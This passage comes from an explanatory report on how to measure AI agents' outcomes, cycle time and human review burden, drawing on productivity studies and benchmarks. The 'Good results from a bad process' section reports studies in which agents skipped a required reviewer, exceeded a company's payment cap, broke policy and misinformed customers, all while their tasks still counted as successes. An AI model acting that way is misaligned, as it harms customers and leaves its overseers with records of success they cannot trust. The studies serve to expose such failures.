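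*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, finds a contradiction in promising both automation and oversight. To find an error in a fluent analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, and working it out takes the time that the tool was supposed to free. Human minutes per result are useful evidence of whether oversight is happening. If officials approve long analyses after 30 seconds each, they are providing little real oversight.

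### Good results from a bad process

Agents can also reach an acceptable result by breaking the workflow's rules. In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues simulated company workflows in which agents with different roles shared the work, and tested ten AI models in each workflow.

In one of these workflows, the agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract, and only one reviewer had access to the relevant company policy. The workflow bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 episodes (62.1%). Reviewers were then less likely to detect the contract's decisive problem. But the whole chain of failures continued through to approval in only six episodes, because later steps can stop a failure that began earlier. An owner who looked only at final approvals would see little wrong and might remove one of those later steps as unnecessary.

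In another workflow, five service agents could each pay compensation to the same customer. Their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 episodes, although each agent could stay within its own limit and the customer's request could still go through. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked earlier payments less often. A poorly chosen outcome target can therefore make the process worse. The researchers built these workflows to expose such failures, so the rates are not estimates of how often they occur in real companies.

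Single agents also break rules while achieving good results. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the runs the test counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or misinforming the customer. An AI model judged most of these violations.

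Violation counts can mix serious violations with trivial ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score. One of the rules the model broke required a calculator tool for arithmetic, and another prohibited sending a message and using a tool in the same step.

A broader definition of the outcome would catch some of these failures. An acceptance check could cover both the broken cap, which appears in the payment records, and the false information, which is part of what the customer receives. But it would not catch a skipped authorisation for a request that turned out to be legitimate, so an organisation also needs a record of the steps.

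Step records also help locate the fault. In 70 of 90 episodes of a third workflow, restricted information reached someone without permission to see it. Ma and colleagues traced the problem to the point where one agent delegated the request to another. They changed the workflow to pass the original requester's permissions along with the request, and no leak occurred in 20 new runs.

### Results that do not travel

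In the comparison of A and B, which agent was better depended on the length of the shop's own review, so another shop could get the opposite result from the same two agents. Outcomes at one organisation are therefore a poor forecast of outcomes at others.

Effects vary even within one study. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated speedup. The 25% figure is probably too high, because the highest estimate in any group is partly due to luck. METR (2026) considers the experiment's data unreliable because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speedup too small.

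Test scores can also fail to show how well a system will work in practice. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. Technical measures appeared in 83% of them, while economic measures and measures of how people work with the system each appeared in 30%. They describe medical systems that were 90% to 95% accurate in tests but did not fit clinicians' routines, so hospitals reduced them to a limited advisory role.

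Measures of autonomy do not solve this problem, though a time horizon can help a buyer who has no records yet and whose work resembles the test tasks.

An organisation's outcome figures are more useful to others when it reports the parts of the formula separately. A second organisation can do little with "forty human minutes per accepted fix". If the first reports no questions, 20 minutes of review per proposed fix and 50% acceptance, the second can substitute its own review time. It would still need a short trial, because its defects and its standard of acceptance may differ.

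### When autonomy and results rise together

Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell, perhaps because the models improved. If success and autonomy usually rose together, autonomy would be a convenient proxy for results. But organisations may also give more autonomy to agents with good records, in which case the autonomy results from the agents' success.

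Lijo's model of checking gives a rule for when to grant that independence. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a fault and ten minutes to repair it, while a fault that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with. Checking stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no faults. The freedom of the shop's agent to merge would be good evidence of quality if the owner had granted it after such a test, but no evidence if the owner had granted it on the first day.

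Independence is also a direct benefit when it doesn't reduce the quality of the work. If B could keep its 80% acceptance rate without asking questions, it would need 25 human minutes per fix instead of 35, and the formula would count that saving.

### Which decision needs which measure

Wu and colleagues suggest deciding how much to delegate by asking whether a qualified person can inspect the result, whether someone can correct an error before it causes serious harm, and how much is at stake. Outcome measures are most useful where people can inspect the results and undo the errors, while other decisions need different evidence.

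| Decision | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent for work the organisation can sample | Human minutes and cost per accepted result, with faults found later | An agent that asks nothing may need more review and more retries |
| Planning reviewers' time | Review minutes per attempt and number of attempts | Rejected work takes up reviewers' time too |
| Making a shortlist before any trial | Time horizon or test results on similar tasks | Another organisation's outcomes partly reflect its own reviewers |
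| Setting what an agent may do without approval | Its permissions, whether people can undo its actions, and the cost of a failure | A short record without failures cannot rule out rare disasters |
| Showing an auditor that an agent followed the rules | A record of its steps and approvals | A correct result can follow a skipped check |

To decide whether to remove a human review, the shop's owner would need to know how many faults the review catches and what the agent could damage if a fault got through. The team could roll back the postage fix within minutes, but it might never recover deleted orders.

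## Which outcome measures are used in practice?

Few published evaluations of agents include the figures these decisions require. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found economic measures in only 30% of the papers they reviewed. They searched Google Scholar and a preprint archive for work published between January 2023 and April 2025. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers, a third settled their disagreements, and 84 papers remained. The team recorded whether each paper had at least one measure of technical performance, of how people work with the system, of safety or governance, and of economic impact.

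Safety or governance measures appeared in 53% of the papers. Only 15% combined technical measures with measures of how people work with the system, and 5% followed a system over time. Even these figures reflect lenient counting, because one measure was enough to count, and a language model standing in for a satisfied user counted as human-centred evaluation. The review's separate figures for academic and industry papers are unreliable, because they put technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, which is inconsistent with 83% of all papers.

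In a newer count, *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents, published up to March 2026, by their main concern. Of these, 105 focused on how agents behave during a task, and only 14 on whether a system stays acceptable as its memory, software and surroundings change over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the quality of the work.

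### What teams check once an agent is running

Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do privately. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those practitioners, 86 had a system in production or a pilot. The percentages below come from those 86, though every question was optional and some received only about 30 answers.

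Of these practitioners, 80% had built an agent to raise productivity, 72% to save hours of human work, and only 12% to reduce risk. The interviewed teams commonly measure productivity by comparing the total time to completion with and without the agent, which is close to comparing cycle times. Pan and colleagues suggest that time savings are popular partly because they are easy to measure, whereas reduced risk takes a long time to show.

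Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the work. Another 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. One interviewed team had replaced a mix of staff procedures and older software with a human resources agent, so it had no single system to compare the agent with. Without a baseline, a team cannot tell how much time its agent saves, even if it records how long the agent takes.

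Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. When asked how teams evaluate their agents, 74% of survey respondents named checks by people, 52% named an AI model acting as judge, and 42% named automatic rules. Respondents could choose several methods.

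Teams rely heavily on human checking partly because some agents' mistakes take a long time to show up. A team with a coding agent can compile the code and run its tests within minutes, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events about agents, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports less confidence among 27 surveyed companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that updating the model improved their product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, so they had no basis for calculating a pass rate.

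An agent can also lose its intended users even if it passes every benchmark, as *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out. A company's monitoring would show falling use, but not whether people distrusted the results, found the agent awkward to use or no longer needed to do the task.

### What a benchmark finally accepts

Benchmarks differ in what an agent must deliver to pass. Xu and colleagues sort them by the object on which final acceptance depends.

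| What the benchmark accepts | Example | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | ConvFinQA | It runs the model's calculations for a chain of linked questions about a financial report and compares the results with reference answers |
| An artifact, such as a file or program | ScienceAgentBench | It runs the agent's program and checks the output against criteria for that task |
| The state of an environment | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | It inspects the final state of an isolated computer system, whatever commands the agent used |
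| A workflow | ToolSandbox | It looks for required milestones in the record of steps and gives a score of zero if a forbidden event occurred |

Each way of accepting a result leaves something unchecked. In CRMArena, agents query a company's customer records, but the benchmark scores only the answer, so an agent can reach a correct answer through a faulty query and still get credit. Checking the final state lets the agent complete the task in different ways, but the check must also detect unwanted changes. WorkBench therefore compares five databases with their correct final contents and counts the side effects.

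Of the 79 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues classify, 23 accept an answer, 21 an artifact, 11 an environment state and 23 a workflow, while one accepts both answers and artifacts. "Workflow" here means the agent's steps and how they depend on each other. It doesn't cover the whole path from request to accepted result, so it excludes time spent waiting for a reviewer. Xu and colleagues list time taken as a performance measure for only one of the 79, an investment research test called FrontierFinance, although other benchmarks may record it separately.

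The scores are also hard to compare because one benchmark may give credit for each requirement met, while another gives credit only for tasks that meet every requirement. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements on every task scores 90% under the first rule and zero under the second. A company would need to know which rule is closer to how it decides whether to accept work, since a contract with one wrong clause may be useless, while a report with one weak chart may still be usable.

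### EnterpriseVal and its bank pilot

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a company should rely on AI for a particular workflow. The method evaluates the whole configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and human reviewers. Any change to the configuration, such as a shorter review, requires a new evaluation.

The method gives each system an autonomy level from A0 to A4. These levels describe what a system does, whereas ExxonMobil's A1 to A5 describe what an organisation permits. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

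| Level | What the system does | Measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Answers questions | None |
| A1 | Drafts text from given sources, which a person edits | Unsupported statements, accuracy of citations, coverage of required content and policy, time saved after review, cost per successful task, review time, and how many faults reviewers catch or accept |
| A2 | Uses tools to retrieve information, extract data and check rules | Share of the requested work attempted, and consistency over repeated runs |
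| A3 | Carries out many steps, with human checkpoints | Recovery from tool failures, policy violations, suitable requests for help, incidents during simulated attacks, and unplanned human interventions |
| A4 | Acts on other systems within limits, with human review afterwards | None |

A separate scale, from C1 to C4, rates the consequences of an error. C1 covers internal, reversible errors, and C4 covers regulatory, customer or financial harm. The two scales together determine how thorough the evaluation must be:

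$$E = \left\lceil \frac{a + c}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here $a$ is the autonomy level number, $c$ is the consequence tier number, and the brackets mean rounding up. An assistant that drafts credit memos, at A1 and C3, gets $E = 2$. Level 2 calls for at least 100 graded units (such as sentences or citations), a check that graders agree, confidence intervals and at least two runs per task. Level 3 adds tests of whether the agent succeeds in every one of at least four runs, a limit on cost per successful task and a log of the agent's steps. Level 4 adds simulated attacks, independent validation and monitoring after deployment.

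A4 adds no measures of its own, but it raises $E$. For an A4 agent, $E$ is 4 if the agent's errors could alter records or decisions (C3) or cause outside harm (C4). If the errors are internal and reversible, $E$ is only 3, so the rule doesn't require monitoring after deployment, even though people review the agent's actions only afterwards.

The company sets two thresholds for each measure before it sees any results. It rejects a system that misses the lower threshold on any measure. A system that meets the higher threshold on every measure can be used more widely, and anything in between gets conditional approval, for example with extra review. Ali and colleagues apply the thresholds to the less favourable end of each confidence interval, so a lucky result in a small test should not be enough for approval.

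They tried the method on three workflows at a global bank:

- **Credit memos.** People graded drafts from two models. With Gemini 2.5, 88% of citations were to passages the draft had used, and 1.6% of sentences made claims that the sources did not support. The figures for Llama 4 were 76% and 3.2%. But when a checking step compared the drafts with the bank's credit policy, it found 95% of the required items with Llama 4 and 80% with Gemini. Nobody timed the work.
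- **Rewriting procedures.** The owners of ten documents estimated how long each would take to rewrite by hand and how long the AI's version would take to correct. For the seven documents that the newer version of the system rewrote, the averages were 25.0 and 2.9 hours, a saving of 88%. Nobody graded whether the rewritten procedures were accurate.
- **Assessing financial controls.** Results are pending.

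The pilot did not record sample sizes, confidence intervals or how well graders agreed, so it could not apply the method's own approval rule properly. It also did not measure both quality and time for any workflow. An 88% time saving would be worth little if the new text had dropped a regulatory step. The preparation was still useful because it revealed that the original plan for the third workflow would have had the AI model grade its own output.

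Ali and colleagues also propose a formula for annual value, which subtracts the expected cost of errors that reviewers miss. They approximate the chance of such an error per task by multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of faults that reviewers miss. If 1.6% of sentences are unsupported and reviewers catch 70% of faults, the result is 0.016 × 0.3, or about 0.5%. But the 1.6% rate is per sentence, not per task. A 50-sentence memo would contain 0.8 unsupported sentences on average, and reviewers would miss 0.24, about 50 times as many as the formula implies. The formula also subtracts review time twice, first in calculating the time saved and then as a separate cost.

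### Gates and clocks in different fields

Fields that use agents differ in what work must pass and in what, if anything, they time.

| Field | Validation gate | Clock | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and deployment pipelines | Compilation, tests and review | From a recorded change to its release | Measured in routine work |
| Bioinformatics | Stages from an illustrative output to a new experiment | None in the stages | A review of published systems |
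| Drug development | Human approvals, with evidence in proportion to risk | None in the risk score | A proposal based partly on interviews |
| Simulation-backed planning | A simulated run, fixed constraints and an operator's decision | First response, verification and whole process | Measured on virtual production lines |

**Build and deployment pipelines** have the advantage that software runs most of the checks and records the times. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in an isolated environment, and its changes had to pass strict automated checks before they reached live systems. The other teams restricted their agents more tightly, and 16 of the 20 used workflows with steps that people had laid out in advance.

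In bioinformatics, an analysis can run without error and still use the wrong statistical method. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) therefore rates three things separately. *Function* covers what a system does, such as planning or repairing its own errors. *Evidence* covers the sources behind its claims, and *validation* covers how thoroughly it has been tested for a particular use.

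Validation has five stages, and each requires the ones before it. At V0, the system has only produced an illustrative output, such as a plan. At V1 it has run an analysis, and at V2 someone else has enough detail to replay that analysis. V3 requires a suitable scientific check, such as a benchmark or expert assessment under a set protocol. V4 requires a new experiment on something the system proposed, such as editing a gene with a guide RNA it suggested.

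Pham and Hy mapped 109 systems. Most reached stage V3, seven reached V4 and none remained at V0. They stress that performing more functions does not make a system more autonomous or better. Their stages do not measure time, so two systems at V3 could differ greatly in how long a scientist waits for a usable result.

In *VITAL*, a 2026 paper on **drug development**, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as clinical operations, data science and security. The specialists thought checking final outputs was not enough. An agent that ranks hospitals as trial sites could read the study's requirements correctly and retrieve accurate recruitment records, but still give a misleading ranking because a hand-off between its components left out the sites' current capacity.

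A reviewer who sees only the ranking may be unable to notice the omission. Burugupalli and colleagues demonstrated the framework by working through four uses and showing what evidence each would require, but they did not measure speed or error rates.

**Simulation-backed planning** has the most detailed time measurements. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) presents a system for adjusting four virtual production lines on which robots sort surgical instruments. An operator describes a change in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a structured request. The system then generates up to three candidate plans, runs them in a simulation, rejects any that break a constraint and recommends the best of the rest. The operator decides whether to adopt it.

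They timed three intervals:

- The *first reviewable response* is the first reply that tells the operator what to do next. It took 12.94 seconds on average and might be only a request for missing information.
- *Verification* is the time needed to run the simulation and collect its evidence, excluding the simulator's initial start-up. It averaged 164.39 seconds.
- The *end-to-end time* runs from the request to the last record needed to judge the outcome. It averaged 607.69 seconds, or about ten minutes.

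An owner who saw only the first figure would think the system almost 50 times as fast as the last figure indicates. The averages come from different sets of cases, so subtracting one from another does not show where the remaining time went. Even the longest interval excludes the time people later spent reading and judging the records, so it is shorter than a cycle time that ends at acceptance.

The system met expectations in 18 of 28 test cases. Some of these successes were refusals. When the operator demanded at least 120 instruments an hour on every line, all three candidate plans fell short in simulation, and the system correctly recommended none. Of ten requests for a change of plan, it completed only three without manual correction. In one failure, the operator asked it to prioritise instruments other than scissors, but it turned the request into "first come, first served" and simulated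 the wrong plan. A simulation that checks only whether a plan works cannot catch such an error. These results come from a laboratory test in which the researchers acted as the operators and used no physical production line.

### Why some frameworks keep an autonomy index

Several of these frameworks still record autonomy beside outcomes. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the AI company Writer, propose eleven measures. They include the share of goals completed, the time to a usable result, business value per dollar of operating cost, and an *autonomy index*:

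$$\text{autonomy index} = 1 - \frac{\text{human interventions}}{\text{task steps}}$$

If people intervene five times in an audit with 50 steps, the index is 0.9. It is kept because an agent that needs less help lets a company handle more work without adding staff.

That is a good reason to measure human effort, but the index measures it poorly. An agent that took 100 steps over the same audit and also needed five interventions would score 0.95, although it needed just as much help. The index also counts a one-word approval the same as an hour of correction. Xu and colleagues describe READY, a study which found that agents with similar accuracy when working alone can need different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard. Minutes of human work per accepted result would measure that difference directly.

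AlShikh and colleagues illustrate their measures with 3,000 simulated task outcomes and report that a "hybrid" type of agent did best, completing 88.8% of goals. They drew these outcomes at random from distributions they had chosen, and no agent carried out the tasks. The ranking therefore reflects their assumptions about each type of agent.

In the bank's method and the drug-development framework, autonomy helps determine how much evidence a system needs before anyone relies on it. Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish *nominal autonomy*, the actions that the planned workflow permits, from *effective autonomy*, the actions a system could plausibly take through its tools, passwords and network connections if a safeguard failed. They base the risk rating on effective autonomy, so an agent that is only allowed to suggest changes gets a higher rating if it has a password that would let it make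 them.

Burugupalli and colleagues' scale of agent autonomy has ten steps, from retrieving information to changing its own decision rules. The evaluator multiplies the step number by factors for how hard the action is to undo, how hard the process is to inspect and how much patients could be affected. An agent that plans and runs its own analysis of disease data starts at 8. The first two factors are 1 because its results are easy to reject and its steps are visible, and the third is 1.25 because it could affect patients indirectly. The resulting score of 10 just reaches the "high" category. A patient factor of 1.2 would have given 9.6, which is "moderate". They call the factors illustrative and expect organisations to set their own, so a score near a category boundary is weak grounds for a decision by itself.

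### The measures side by side

The table combines measures from these frameworks and from the study of work in general. The measures' blind spots suggest which ones to use together, such as review burden and reviewer catch rate.

| Measure | Definition | Unit | Data needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation pass rate | Share of attempts that pass a named gate | % | The result of every attempt at that gate | Faults that the gate does not test for |
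| Acceptance rate | Share of attempts that the person entitled to decide finally accepts | % | All attempts and final decisions | Careless acceptance, and faults that appear later |
| Cycle time | Elapsed time from the start of the work to acceptance | Hours or days | Times for both points | Quality, and how much of the time was waiting |
| Time to first reviewable response | Time from a request to a reply that allows a next step | Seconds or minutes | Times of requests and replies | Whether a usable result ever follows |
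| Throughput | Accepted items per unit of time | Items per week | Dates of acceptance | Differences in size, since splitting work raises the count |
| Rework rate | Share of items that need repair after a failed check or a later fault | % | Repairs linked to the original items | Repairs that nobody links to their cause |
| Review burden | Human review time per item | Minutes | Records of reviewers' working time | Whether reviewers read carefully |
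| Reviewer catch rate | Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers find | % | A review exercise with known faults | Real faults that are harder to see than planted ones |
| Cost per accepted result | Model fees and staff costs divided by accepted results | Money | Fees, paid time and acceptance decisions | Damage from faults that got through |
| Consistency | Share of tasks on which all of a set number of runs succeed | % | Repeated runs of each task | Changes in conditions between runs |
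| Robustness | Loss of performance when a stated condition changes | Percentage points | Matched runs with and without the change | Disturbances that nobody tested |
| Unplanned intervention rate | Share of runs in which a person steps in outside the planned checkpoints | % | A log of interventions | Problems that nobody noticed |
| Continued use | Share of intended users who still use the agent after a set period | % | Usage records and a list of intended users | Why people stopped |

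The invented online shop could calculate cycle time, pass rates and throughput from the history of each fix, but it would need a new record to measure review burden. For the postage fix, the tests passed at 10:40 on Monday and the reviewer replied at 15:00, but the history doesn't show how much of those four hours and 20 minutes the reviewer spent reading the code. To measure the reviewer's catch rate, the owner would have to plant faults in some of the fixes and keep those faults from reaching customers.

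## How is cycle time measured, and do agents shorten it?

An agent can write a software change in minutes, but the change may then wait days for review. Faster writing shortens cycle time only if waiting, checking and repairs do not grow in turn. Most records companies published in 2026 show teams starting much more work and finishing somewhat more, but the records conflict on whether a given piece of work reaches its users sooner.

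### Where the time goes

The postage fix, a made-up example, took 24 hours from report to merge. The table divides those hours by who or what had the fix, and separates the first attempt from the rework.

| | First attempt | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is running | 40 min | 40 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Automated tests are checking the fix | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| A person is handling the fix, or it is waiting for one | 4 h 40 min | 17 h 30 min | 22 h 10 min |
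| Total | 5 h 30 min | 18 h 30 min | 24 h |

Rework made up 77% of the cycle time, mostly because the fix waited overnight for its second review.

The third row combines waiting time and human checking time because the fix's history doesn't separate them. A team that wants to speed up needs to know which takes longer, since another reviewer might shorten the wait, while smaller changes would shorten the checking.

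Human working time is separate from cycle time. Suppose the developer took five minutes to assign the report, and the reviewer spent 15 minutes on the fix on Monday and five on Tuesday. People then worked for 25 minutes in a 24-hour cycle. If the reviewer had started each review as soon as the tests passed, the fix would have merged at 11:30 on Monday, after two and a half hours. Human minutes per accepted result would be the same in both cases, but the customer would wait almost ten times as long in the first.

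Throughput can also stay the same while cycle time changes. A reviewer who gets through eight fixes a day has the same throughput whether each fix waited an hour or a week.

### Why more open work means longer waits

Throughput and cycle time are nevertheless connected through the amount of unfinished work. The operations researcher John Little published the relationship in 1961, and it now carries his name:

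$$\text{average work in progress} = \text{throughput} \times \text{average cycle time}$$

Suppose a team has 60 open changes on an average day and finishes 12 a day. Over 100 days, its changes accumulate 60 × 100 = 6,000 days of open time. The team finishes 1,200 changes, so the average change is open for about five days. Changes already open at the start or still open at the end make this figure slightly inexact, but they hardly matter over a long period.

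The team then adopts agents. Starting a change becomes so easy that the number of open changes doubles, but the number finished rises by less.

| | Before | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Open changes | 60 | 120 |
| Changes finished per day | 12 | 15 |
| Average cycle time | 5 days | 8 days |

Throughput has risen by 25% and cycle time by 60%. A manager who saw only the number of finished changes would call the agents a success, even though the average change now takes three days longer. The team would have to keep no more than 75 changes open at once to finish 15 a day with a cycle time of five days.

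Little's law assumes a stable process, in which work arrives as fast as it leaves, and a process isn't stable while the number of open changes is growing. If the team starts 18 changes a day and finishes 15, the number of open changes grows by three a day, from 60 to 120 in 20 days. If the team handles changes in order, the cycle time of finished changes lags behind this growth, because the changes that merge today were started when fewer were open. The average age of open changes gives an earlier warning.

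The team also has to decide what counts as finished. If 15 changes leave each day but reviewers reject three of them, eight days is the average time to a decision, whether the change was accepted or rejected. The average for accepted changes alone may be longer or shorter.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from a newsletter by the software company CircleCI, applies the law to coding agents. It argues that developers once could not start many changes because each took a long time to write, and that agents have removed this limit. It adds that the law does not explain what limits throughput, and that reducing the number of open changes does not automatically raise throughput.

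### The effect of speeding up one step

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about faster processors that applies equally to workflows. If one step takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes $S$ times as fast:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

In a blog post on AI coding tools, Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of the software development lifecycle. If writing code becomes twice as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of 14% to 21%, slightly less than the 15% to 25% Dubach calculates. Even if writing code took no time, the whole lifecycle would be only 33% to 54% faster.

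In the shop, the agent ran for 80 minutes of the 24 hours. An agent twice as fast would save 40 minutes, and one that wrote instantly would save 80.

A similar gap appears in Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026), which draw on data from over 2,500 teams. Fully agentic teams cut their cycle time by 16% in six months, but their "lead time to value" by only 4%. If the rest of the process took as long as before, cycle time would be about a quarter of lead time to value. Plandek sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in showing that faster coding is not enough.

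Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but they may not when people do some of them. Agents that write faster can send more changes to the same reviewers, which lengthens the queue and offsets some of the time saved. A small saving can also have a large effect. Suppose the shop's reviewer goes home at 15:30 on Monday, just as the tests pass. An agent twice as fast would have had the new test ready and passing by 15:20. After five minutes of reading, the fix would have merged at 15:25, more than 17 hours earlier than it did.

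### Experiments on working time

Randomised experiments avoid many of the problems of workplace records, and METR has run two with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

In the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. On average, participants overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. These results are now historical because they concern the tools of early 2025.

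The second began in August 2025. METR (2026) reported on it in February 2026, with data from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

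Both later intervals include zero, so by themselves they are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by more than estimated, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Its main reason is that the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

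For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the experiment three of the tasks on which AI helps, two of the remaining seven benefit, and the measured saving is only 14%.

TFD estimated how large this distortion could be by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half gained about as much as the biggest beneficiaries in the data. This raised the estimated speedup from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could change the estimate and is not a best guess.

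METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Others said they chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, or that the quality of the finished work differed.

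Working with several agents at once also made tasks harder to time. Participants often did something unrelated while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Suppose a developer needs an hour for each of three tasks by hand. With three agents in parallel, each task takes two hours from start to finish, but all three are done after two and a half hours. Each task takes twice as long, but throughput rises by 20%. Researchers would therefore conclude that AI slows people down if they measured the elapsed time per task, but that it speeds them up if they counted finished tasks.

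METR measured the time developers spend on a task, which excludes the days a change may wait for someone else. Even a reliable 18% speedup would not show that changes reach users 18% sooner.

Developers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speedup of three times. The same people's median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. These tasks go much faster with AI but add less value than the time saved would suggest.

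Readers have good reason to doubt the numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

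In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The drop could reflect more time spent correcting AI output, or a change in what developers consider normal. These figures cover hours of work, not cycle time.

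### What companies' own systems record

Records from version control, test pipelines and task trackers cover more of the process from request to release, but the companies that publish this data usually sell something that their findings make more attractive.

CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, so it benefits if customers see validation and integration as the bottleneck. Confident Commit summarises the company's study of more than 22 million pipeline runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter, the number of pipelines active on a typical day had risen 40% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but only 17% on main branches, which hold accepted code. The median main-branch pipeline ran about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the second quarter. The most active 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times.

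The pipelines that run the automated checks finished faster and succeeded more often, and teams repaired broken main branches sooner. In the postage fix, however, the tests took only 30 minutes out of 24 hours, so faster pipelines would have made little difference to the total.

*More code, less delivery* (Bowley, 2026) criticises the company's earlier annual report for measuring throughput by pipeline runs per day. That report (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) found that average daily runs had risen by 59% in a year, with almost all of the increase among the top teams. Bowley points out that a run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. An agent that tests its code after every small edit can produce a dozen runs for one change. The data fit the idea that teams are starting more work than they finish, but they do not include cycle times.

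Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) includes data on how long tasks spend at each stage, based on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
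| Average time a task spends in progress | +225.2% |
| Average time a task is waiting | +81.8% |
| Median time to the first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in quality assurance | +33.7% |
| Lead time from code commit to production | +480.4% |

If the figures are right, developers finish a third more tasks, but the tasks take far longer at every stage. The lead time figure is based on only about 10% of the dataset and varies widely between organisations, so Faros advises against relying on the exact number. It attributes the slower reviews to code submitted before it is ready. Larger changes may also slow reviews, since the average pull request grew by 51.3%.

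By Little's law, if tasks per developer rose by 33.7% and the time in progress by 225.2%, each developer should have about 1.337 × 3.252 = 4.3 times as many tasks in progress as before. Yet the number of tasks a developer touches in a day rose by only 17.7%, and the number of tasks in progress with no activity for a week rose by 26%. These smaller increases don't seem to account for all the extra open tasks. The figures for tasks per developer and time in progress may come from different sets of teams, or the process may not have been stable enough for Little's law to apply.

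Faros calculated percentage changes team by team but does not explain how it combined them, and the method could also exaggerate the increases. Suppose one team's time rises from one day to ten, or 900%, while another's falls from ten days to five, or 50%. The mean of the two percentage changes is +425%, but the average time across both teams rises only 36%, from 5.5 days to 7.5. Faros also reported only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so any that showed no clear change are missing.

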